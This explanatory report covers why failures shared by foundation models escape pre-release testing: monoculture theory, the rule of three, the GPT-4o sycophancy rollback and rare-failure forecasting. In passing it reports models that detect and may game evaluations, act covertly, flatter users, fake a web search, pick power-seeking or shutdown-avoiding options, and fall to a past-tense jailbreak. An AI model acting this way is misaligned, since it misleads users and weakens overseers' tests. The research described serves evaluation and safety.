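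*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the harm. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) If firms choose their own sources of advice, the people they hire are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible combination of sources. The proof compares that best combination with the one the firms settle on, where no firm can gain by changing its source. If at least half of the best total comes from candidates whom other firms have already hired by the time a firm's turn comes, the firms together already have that half. Otherwise, more than half comes from candidates who would still be available, and each firm could go after its share of them by changing its source. Since no firm would gain by doing so, the people the firms already hire must be worth at least as much as those candidates.

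The ceiling holds for any number of firms, but only if each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If sources can violate this condition without limit, the loss has no ceiling. A source that makes random mistakes usually meets the condition, but a model that consistently marks down good applicants from one group may not, and that is the kind of shared error that would worry a deployer most.

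The benefit of using more accurate models can also outweigh the harm from the mistakes they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated hiring markets and found that firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. Firms did best with the latest models, which shared more mistakes than randomly chosen models did but were individually the most accurate.

All of these results are about competition for the same people. Once one firm has hired Ann, the other can't. Hospitals don't compete in this way when they draft discharge letters, so the theorem does not apply to that use.

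### Exclusion, agency and information

Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture, or at least about the case against it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine objections about exclusion, agency and information, mostly in hiring, and conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose.

Critics fear that if all employers use one algorithm, a person it rejects once will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without, whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. In their example, three candidates compete for two jobs and all rankings are equally likely. A given candidate goes without a job a third of the time either way, in 2 of 6 cases with a shared ranking and 12 of 36 with two separate rankings.

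The reply depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan grant that if firms instead accept everyone above a fixed score, more people are accepted when the firms use separate algorithms. Medicine, which they leave to future work, often resembles that case. Suppose a model misses 10% of tumours of a certain kind, and a patient gets a second opinion from another hospital. If the second hospital's model has the same error rate but its errors are independent, both hospitals miss the tumour 1% of the time. If both run the same model on the same scan, they both miss it 10% of the time, and no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result.

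*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from real hiring. It analysed about four million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. A single vendor, pymetrics, had screened all of them by having applicants play online games. It used 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model, and 42 of the models served more than one company. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently turned people down at the average rate of 41.8%, only about 0.02% would have received no recommendation. A more careful comparison, using each position's own rate, still found that more people were rejected for every position they applied for than chance would produce.

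That excess doesn't prove the models were wrong about these people, since someone badly suited to ten similar jobs should fail to get any of them. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment looked independent, but the researchers had made the applications about equally appealing, which removed many of the real differences that can make one person fail repeatedly.

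Bommasani and colleagues also tested a sample of 939 applicants against 495 of the vendor's models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so sharing a vendor shut nobody out entirely, but it did make the search longer for some people. An applicant would need about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. Sharing can also affect groups differently. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that more similar rankings make the overall outcome more efficient, but that inequality can grow if the rankings agree more about one group than another.

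The objection about agency has two opposite versions. The first is that people lose the chance to learn from a rejection and do better at the next firm, because the next firm uses the same score. Hedden and Raghavan call this a caricature, since a sensible algorithm would consider new qualifications. But the vendor that Bommasani and colleagues studied came fairly close to it, storing applicants' game results and reusing them for up to 330 days. The second is that a single algorithm is too easy to game because everyone can study it. Hedden and Raghavan answer that, with many algorithms, an applicant may still do best by picking one firm and gaming its algorithm.

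They take the objection about information more seriously. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms with separate estimates of each person's quality chose better people than firms that shared one estimate of the same accuracy. But firms that pooled their separate estimates and shared the average chose the best people.

A similar problem arises over time when people share results. Suppose people always choose whichever of two treatments has looked better so far. If they all see the same results, a run of bad luck may put everyone off the better treatment. Groups that don't see each other's results are less likely to all give up on it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, people who share a single record are more likely to miss the better option. They add that online platforms often try less promising options on purpose, which reduces the problem.

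Hedden and Raghavan admit that a combined system would be hard to build, because someone would first have to collect and pay for all the separate judgements. It would also do nothing about outages. If one provider runs it, an outage cuts off every user at once. Hedden and Raghavan compare the quality of decisions, and their models do not include outages.

### What sharing can improve

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when there is a single algorithm, because every result traces back to one ranking. The same is true of other faults. Suppose a mistake affects one patient per hospital every ten days, and somebody recognises the pattern after five cases. A hospital with its own tool would take 50 days to reach five cases. If 100 hospitals share a tool and report every case to its provider, the provider receives five cases within half a day. If each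 hospital had a separate tool with its own mistake, 500 patients would be affected before all the mistakes were recognised, compared with five for the shared tool. The shared tool loses this advantage if each hospital keeps the reports in its own complaint files.

Repairs are faster too. Windows users each had to install a security fix on their own machines, but when a provider repairs the model on its servers, every deployer that calls it gets the repair. Any new fault in the repair would also reach all of them at once.

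A shared tool may be more reliable than separate ones because its users can pool their money for testing. If each of the 100 hospitals can afford £20,000, together they can spend £2 million testing one tool. Any improvement in reliability is a gain if harm is proportional to the number of failures, but if harm grows faster than that, the improvement may have to be very large. In the emergency example, the shared tool would have to fail on fewer than one day in 66,000, or about once in 180 years, to do no more harm than separate tools that each fail on one day in 100.

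That comparison makes the separate tools look better than they are, because it assumes they fail independently. Hedden and Raghavan consider independence implausible even for algorithms from different developers, since they often learn from overlapping data. Tools from different companies may also use the same foundation model. If all 100 separate tools fail together on one day in 1,000, they leave an average of about ten emergency patients a day without care instead of 0.15. The shared tool then has to fail on no more than about one day in 1,000 to match them.

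## Why tests before release miss failures

In the hospital example, the tools were known to fail on one day in 100, but nobody has such a figure for the mistakes of a new foundation model. Its provider runs many tests before release, yet some faults turn up only after deployers have built the model into their products. One reason is that even a large set of tests is tiny compared with the number of queries the model will answer. The other reasons concern how tests differ from use.

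### What a thousand clean tests can show

Suppose a provider gives a model 1,000 test questions and finds no serious mistake. If the model's true failure rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. For a model that fails once in 1,000 queries, that is about 37%, so such a model will often pass. To state how much doubt remains, statisticians look for the highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time. With n tests, that is the p for which

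(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This follows from the *rule of three*, which sets the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of tests. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for a new kind of operation because none of their patients had died so far.

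For a model that answers 100 million queries a day, a failure rate of up to 0.3% means up to 300,000 failures a day. ChatGPT was receiving far more queries than that by mid-2025, about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University article *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The true number of failures could be much lower than 300,000, or even zero, because the rule gives only an upper limit. But to bring that limit down to one failure a day, the provider would need to run 300 million tests without a failure.

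*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, notes that the rule holds only for independent trials. Suppose a provider writes ten complaints and rewords each one a hundred times to get 1,000 test questions. If all the versions of a complaint pass or fail together, this amounts to only ten tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

The tests must also resemble use. Suppose all 1,000 test complaints are typed, but 5% of real complaints are scans of handwritten letters. The clean result then says nothing about the scans, and in the worst case the model fails on every one. The upper limit for all complaints becomes

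0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.3%,

or 5.3 million failures a day. If the model misreads just one scan in ten, the scans alone cause 500,000 failures a day, well above the supposed maximum of 300,000. Running ten times as many typed complaints through the model would not help, because it would shrink only the first term.

### Inputs nobody thought to test

A tester can check most of the ways an online payment form might fail, because the form accepts only an amount, a date and an account number. A foundation model accepts any text, and often images too. Bengio noted in 2025 that people use these models for many tasks that nobody anticipated, which makes it hard to assure their safety across all those tasks. Researchers have also got past models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense, according to Bengio and colleagues.

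Information that a user adds in passing can also change a model's answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* gave several models the same 200 diagnostic cases about the mouth and jaw in a neutral form, with a misleading cue and with an authoritative cue. ChatGPT got 57.5% right in the neutral form, 43.5% with the misleading cue and 28.5% with the authoritative one. Gemini got 65%, 53% and 32.5%. Grok and Claude also did worse with each cue.

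A hospital that tested Gemini only on neutral cases would have expected twice the accuracy that the model showed with the authoritative cue. Doctors often have a diagnosis in mind when they ask for a second opinion, and they may well type it in. The cues in the experiment suggested wrong diagnoses, but a doctor's guess is often right, so in practice it might improve the model's answers as often as it worsens them. The hospital can't learn from neutral cases which effect is larger.

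What people ask also changes over time. OpenAI studied a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task and were sending 50% more messages a day. A test set that matched their questions in the first week would have matched them poorly by the sixth month. The inputs to the bank's complaints tool probably change less, because the software company has fixed its task, but new products and scams will still bring new kinds of complaint.

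### Good scores from a less accurate model

Providers often compare versions of a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) showed in an experiment on five models that a model can keep its scores on standard benchmarks while becoming much less reliable elsewhere.

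They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite them in a warmer tone while keeping the facts the same. They then trained each of the five models further on the rewritten replies. Finally, they asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a 2025 preprint, reports in its summary that this training raised models' error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. On plain questions, the average increase was 7.4 points, from original error rates of between 4% and 35%. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The top of the 10-to-30 range therefore presumably comes from particular models under the harder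 conditions. In one of the preprint's examples, a user asked whether shop-bought vegetarian foods commonly contain hidden meat, and a warm model replied that it was glad the user had asked and that many of them can.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran two standard benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on both, while the fifth, the smallest, scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A provider that checked only these results would have had no reason to hold back most of the warm models.

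The extra training alone does not seem to have caused the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt tone, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. One possible explanation is that the models had learnt from human writing that people who want to sound kind often avoid contradicting others.

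Ibrahim and colleagues found the errors with existing sets of questions, before anybody had used the warm models for real work. Their study therefore does not fully support the conclusion Bengio and colleagues draw from it, that some harms surface only during deployment. A provider could have found the same errors if it had guessed that a change of tone might affect answers about medicine. Bengio and colleagues also mention a medical study that supports their point more directly, in which researchers looked at more than 300,000 real interactions and found that models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

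The size of the effect in real products is uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that providers may train their models more carefully, and that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be fairly rare. But a bank's complaints department probably receives more of them than most.

### What deployers add

A provider tests its model, but a deployer's customers use it combined with the deployer's instructions, documents and software. The instructions alone can introduce errors. Ibrahim and colleagues also made three of the original models warmer by instruction, without further training. The effect was weaker and less consistent, but when users stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another. The software company behind the bank's complaints tool could make such a change in an afternoon to meet the bank's request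 for friendlier letters. The provider would never see the new instructions and can't test every set its customers might write.

Many deployers also let the model use other software, for instance to look up an account or issue a refund. Nubank, a large digital bank in Latin America, tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before real customers use them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that these tests caught failed calls to other software and a server set-up missing the component that turns the model's text into such calls. The model's provider could not have found the second fault by testing the model alone, because the fault was in the server set-up.

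Nubank's tests can also miss failures. Some of the tools return made-up responses in the right format instead of acting on real accounts, so the tests can miss faults in the real account system. The bank can run a batch of 100 conversations in under ten minutes, which makes it easy to try out changes. But even if none of them fail, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, by the rule of three.

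### Why developers can't work it out in advance

The developer of a foundation model has all of its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, but can't calculate from them how it will handle a particular complaint. An engineer, by comparison, can calculate roughly how much weight a bridge will bear from its design and the strength of the steel. A foundation model has billions or trillions of parameters, and information is spread so widely among them that researchers often can't say which ones produce a given behaviour. Bengio and colleagues write that methods for explaining a model's internal workings need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

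If an ordinary program read 4/9/2026 in the American order, as April 9, a programmer could search the code for the line that sets the date format. A model has no such line, so someone has to think of testing dates, then give it some and check how it reads them.

Researchers can sometimes detect a chosen trait by examining a model's internal activity. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a simple statistical probe of the activity inside an open-weight model could detect whether the model was treating a text as a test. Those researchers knew which trait they were looking for, and a probe for one trait doesn't identify the others.

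The same limit applies to changes in a model. A developer can't predict the combined effect of several adjustments by adding up their separate effects, so it has to build the combined model and test it. OpenAI did this in April 2025 and still released an update that it withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Each combined many small adjustments. The company first tested the adjustments separately and then evaluated the combined model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how one of these updates went wrong. (*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, whether or not they are right.)

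The update was meant to make better use of users' feedback, remembered details and fresher data. The new version generally did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model felt its behaviour was "slightly off", and some worried about its tone. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests it used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

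OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users found that the new version flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

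OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. This weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also uses such ratings to judge its A/B tests. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on the ratings makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then counts as an improvement in the A/B test. The test was therefore unlikely to catch this fault, even with many more users.

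Because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, it did not actively announce the update, and customers had little warning that their earlier checks might be out of date. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. Those tests should catch the same fault if it returns, but a later update may go wrong in some other way.

### Models that can recognise a test

Models can behave better in tests than in real use, because many of them can now tell the two apart. Li and colleagues gave 12 models transcripts of conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which kind each one was. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's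 older ones.

Ordinary tests may be even easier to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts from several sets of tests that developers commonly run. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every set as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

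A model that can recognise a test may not act differently in one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which repeated earlier work on 37 open models, treats the effect on behaviour as a separate question that researchers have to measure. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. After OpenAI trained its o3 model not to act covertly, the share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. The company cautioned that its models may also have become better at recognising tests, in which case part of the improvement might not carry over to real use. Li and colleagues note that a model may instead behave worse in a test than in real use if it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

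Developers can check whether a model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. The developer of the Beam model compares how often Beam does this in safety tests and in real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without ever mentioning it.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested probably matters little for simple mistakes, because a model that misreads a British date will misread it in a test too. It matters more for behaviour such as deception, where a model can do the right thing but sometimes doesn't.

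### What better tests and staged release can catch

If tests miss failures because they differ from real use, one remedy is to build them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took people's past conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with it and compared the results.

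For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time. The method would also have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which was a new fault. Because the conversations were real, GPT-5.2 classified them as tests about as rarely as it did live traffic.

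The method also made some large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse the browser in this way 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, its forecasts were on average no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, partly because little had changed. The ChatGPT conversations it used also excluded business accounts, the API and anything with a file attached, which are the ways a bank or a hospital would most likely use the model.

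Even this method can miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including such a failure. If the released model has 100 million conversations a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day. Unless statistical forecasting can predict such failures from smaller simulations, the first one will probably involve a real customer.

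A provider can limit the number of customers affected by releasing a model in stages. If it sends 1% of those 100 million daily conversations to the new model, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will appear about 100 times on the first day instead of 10,000 times. If its monitoring picks up the fault, the provider can stop the release before the other 99% of users see it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this worked. During limited use inside the company, a model designed to work alone for long periods showed unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved its safeguards before letting some staff use the model again. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour.

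The April 2025 update had also gone to a small group of users first, and they liked it. A staged release helps only if someone in the first group runs into the fault and recognises it as one. A provider that starts with American customers could go months without hearing about the date error, and then open the model to every British hospital on the same day.

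## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

When a model passes 1,000 test questions without a mistake, the rule of three shows only that its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. That calculation treats every pass alike, although the model may have come much closer to failing some questions than others. A foundation model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same complaint with a sound letter one time and a bad one the next. A provider that measures the probability of a bad letter for each complaint learns something about failures before it has seen any.

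In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, turned this into a way to forecast how a model will behave over far more queries than anyone has tested.

### How the forecast works

Take one bad behaviour, such as promising a refund that the bank doesn't owe. For a query x, the *elicitation probability* p(x) is the share of replies that would show this behaviour if the model answered x over and over. The forecast is of Q(n), the value of p that only one query in n reaches. Q(100,000), for example, is roughly the elicitation probability of the riskiest query among 100,000. The method has five steps:

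1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the real ones, and estimate p(x) for each.
2. Convert each p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the queries by score. With 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for about one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest for about one in 100.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores. S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a and b are the slope and intercept of the line.
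5. Extend the line to S = 1/n and convert the score there back into a probability.

The last step gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

(The paper prints a minus sign before b in the first formula. This looks like a slip, because it doesn't follow from the fitted line.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume it follows the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is nearly straight at the top end. They support this assumption by analogy to how language models improve with more training, but do not prove it.

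In an example with invented numbers, the software company behind the bank's complaints tool tests 1,000 complaints. The riskiest has a 0.1% chance of producing a false promise of a refund, the tenth riskiest has a 0.01% chance, and the eight between them lie on the line. The slope a is then about −8.0 and the intercept b about −22.4. A shortcut is to multiply −log₁₀ p by a fixed number for every tenfold increase in n. That number is 3/4 here, because −log₁₀ p falls from 4 for the tenth riskiest complaint to 3 for the riskiest.

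| Number of complaints, n | −log₁₀ p | Q(n) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% | forecast |

So the riskiest of 100,000 complaints should lead to a false promise about one time in 50. If the company had run each of its 1,000 test complaints only once, it would have had at least an 89% chance of seeing no false promises.

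A failure can be likely overall even when Q(n) is low. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad reply, there is a 63% chance of at least one bad reply. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined chance, which they call the aggregate risk, and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

### How accurate the forecasts were

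Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on dangerous information. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological topics. They then calculated how likely each of four Claude models was to answer each query with one particular harmful sentence. They used a small group of these queries to forecast the highest probability in a much larger group, and compared the forecasts with the actual value.

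When researchers used only 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. A forecast of 1% would count as a success if the true value was anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across a wider range of set-ups, some with as few as 100 test queries, 72% of the forecasts came that close.

When forecasts missed, they were often far off. Across these set-ups, the average error was a factor of about 47, measured on a logarithmic scale. If 72% of the forecasts were off by no more than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was less than 2 percentage points.

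A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, did worse on all three forecasts:

| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one bad reply | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

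The bell curve also underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. For a provider deciding whether to release a model, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate.

A model can give the same dangerous advice in many wordings, so a forecast for one fixed sentence covers only one of them. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average error in forecasting the highest probability fell to a factor of about 1.5. On some topics, no test query produced the information more than half the time, but a later query did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of these cases.

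Another experiment is closer to what deployers face. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a software company writes when it builds a sales or medical assistant on someone else's model. Under each set, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions, one of which would, for instance, give it more power or keep it from being shut down. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. But a model wrote the questions, which were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it does real work.

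These forecasts covered query sets at most about a thousand times larger than the test set, because Jones and colleagues had to run the larger set to check them. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has shown that it does.

Measuring the probabilities can also take a lot of computation. To tell a complaint with a 0.01% chance of a false promise from one with a 0.1% chance, the software company would need tens of thousands of replies to each. Several groups worked on this problem in 2026. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate single rare events with less computation. Jones and colleagues' forecast could use the results. The paper also describes a method that adjusts a model's internal activity so that harmful replies become common, counts them and corrects for the adjustment. *Quantifying Behavioral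 Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) offers estimates that need no access to a model's internals, so in principle a deployer could make them too.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) made reliable forecasts for 70% of its 7,725 queries from lower-compute estimates on the other 30%. This is a much easier test than going from 900 to 90,000, because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. The queries consisted of 25 versions of each of 309 originals, so rewordings of the same question may have been in both groups.

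### When the riskiest queries are of a different kind

The forecast can fail even if the test queries come from the right source. Suppose one complaint in 5,000 is in Welsh, and the model is far more likely to promise a refund in Welsh than in English. A test set of 1,000 complaints has an 82% chance of containing no Welsh at all. In that case, the ten highest scores all belong to English complaints, and the line through them may predict the scores of other English complaints very well. But 100,000 real complaints will include about 20 in Welsh, with scores far above the line.

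*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses this problem and two other sources of error. With only ten points, chance alone makes the forecast somewhat too high on average, which may be why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were too low only 34% of the time. The true curve may also bend beyond the test set, which makes the forecast too low if risk grows faster than the line and too high if risk levels off.

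Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the forecast on real prompts. They used 85,601 messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Their risk score was the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and made each forecast from 44 prompts.

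For every model, the forecast was too low at some of the larger numbers of prompts tested. At the number where each model's forecast was worst, the typical ratio of the true highest probability to the forecast ranged from 5, for one of the smaller Gemma models, to 246, for the largest. Model size did not explain the differences, since the ratio for the smallest Gemma model was 55. Rare kinds of prompt, a bend in the curve or both could have caused the errors, but the measurements don't separate these causes.

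Forty-four prompts is a very small test, and more prompts can change the result. In another analysis, Schwarzer and Niekum used a similar score on the smallest Qwen3 model and forecast ten times beyond the test set. The forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000, so real prompts don't always make the forecast too low. A provider can't correct the forecast with a fixed safety margin, because the direction of the error depends on the score, the model and the size of the test.

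### Training a model to fail predictably

If English complaints carry no information about Welsh ones, no formula applied to English complaints can predict the Welsh results. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model and kept the formula. At each training step they split a large set of prompts at random into a small group and a large one, forecast the highest scores in the large group from the small one, and adjusted the model to reduce

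L = Σⱼ wⱼ (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)².

Here j ranks the large group's scores that lie beyond the range of the small group, starting with the highest at j = 1. The weight wⱼ sets how much each score counts.

A model could make such a forecast come true by becoming more dangerous. In an early version, which used the same split at every step, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum then allowed an adjustment to a score only if it would lower the score. They also penalised the model for drifting from its original replies.

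Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on a small Qwen3 model told to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised by computer, so the small group usually contained none and the large group usually contained at least one. Training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which means the error shrank roughly eightfold, and made the worst leak far less likely. Training the model only to leak less made it about as safe, but reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second test, where a program had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the new method improved the forecast by a factor of 14, and training the program only to do better improved it by a factor of 15. The new method's advantage is therefore not general, although it did better when they also corrected each forecast afterwards.

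The main danger is that training damages the model. The first training runs on the WildChat prompts greatly improved the forecasts but ruined the models' replies. The three models that Schwarzer and Niekum checked gave no usable reply to any of 16 ordinary prompts, and mostly produced asterisks. The penalty for drifting had applied to the wrong point in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence that the method works on real prompts.

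A gentler version, designed to keep each score near its original value, avoided the collapse. On WildChat, the trained models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 groups of prompts not used in training. But the gain was much smaller. The squared error fell by a factor of 3.2, so the error itself shrank by a little less than half.

Only someone who can retrain the model can use the method, which rules out the bank and the software company. The provider must also score the large groups during training, so the method saves effort only if the provider later needs many forecasts from small tests. The WildChat forecasts extended to groups only about eight times the size of the small one, and no trained model had more than 8 billion parameters. A provider that wanted to forecast failures across billions of queries from a test of a million would have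 to extrapolate at least a thousandfold.

### Predicting which tasks a model will fail

A forecast of the worst case in 100,000 does little to help a clerk decide whether to trust the draft for a single complaint. An average benchmark score doesn't help much either. If a model gets 80% of questions right, the best guess from that figure alone is that it has an 80% chance of being right on each question, easy or hard.

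Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used the demands of each question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. They wrote 18 scales, most of which cover an ability, such as logical reasoning, or an area of knowledge. Each runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale, defined as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. If a complaint requires level 4 arithmetic to work out ten years of interest and the model's arithmetic ability is 2, the draft will probably be wrong, however well the model writes.

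To predict success, they trained a simple statistical program on the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. They tested it on random pairs of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong, and scored how often the program gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing would score 0.50. The program averaged 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training, and 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely. Its predicted success rates were off by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. A language model that they trained to predict success from the question's text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks.

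On unfamiliar benchmarks, the program ranks about one pair in four wrongly. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to gaps in the data, since the 20 benchmarks omit some combinations of demands and contain few extremely hard questions. The drop was largest for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The newest models in the preprint, OpenAI's o1 and small versions of DeepSeek's R1, do this, as do most of today's leading models. The program's score for current models on unfamiliar work could therefore be below 0.75, unless broader data closes the gap. *Nature* published the journal version (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) in April 2026.

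A deployer can also ask a model to rate itself, and use the ratings to help predict failures. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to assess themselves on 38 tasks. Earlier work had found that models' stated confidence tends to be too high, so the study also collected six other ratings. On tasks that need a lot of reasoning, a model's rating of the effort required was the best predictor of failure. On tasks that mostly involve recalling facts, its ratings of its ability and confidence were the best predictors.

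With either kind of prediction, the software company could send hard complaints straight to a clerk or to another model. Both kinds of prediction probably work better for hard tasks than for the mistakes that deployers of the same model are most likely to share without noticing. Reading the date 4/9/2026 is easy on all of these scales, so the program would predict success, and nothing would lead a model that misreads the date as 9 April to report low confidence.

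### What the forecasts leave out

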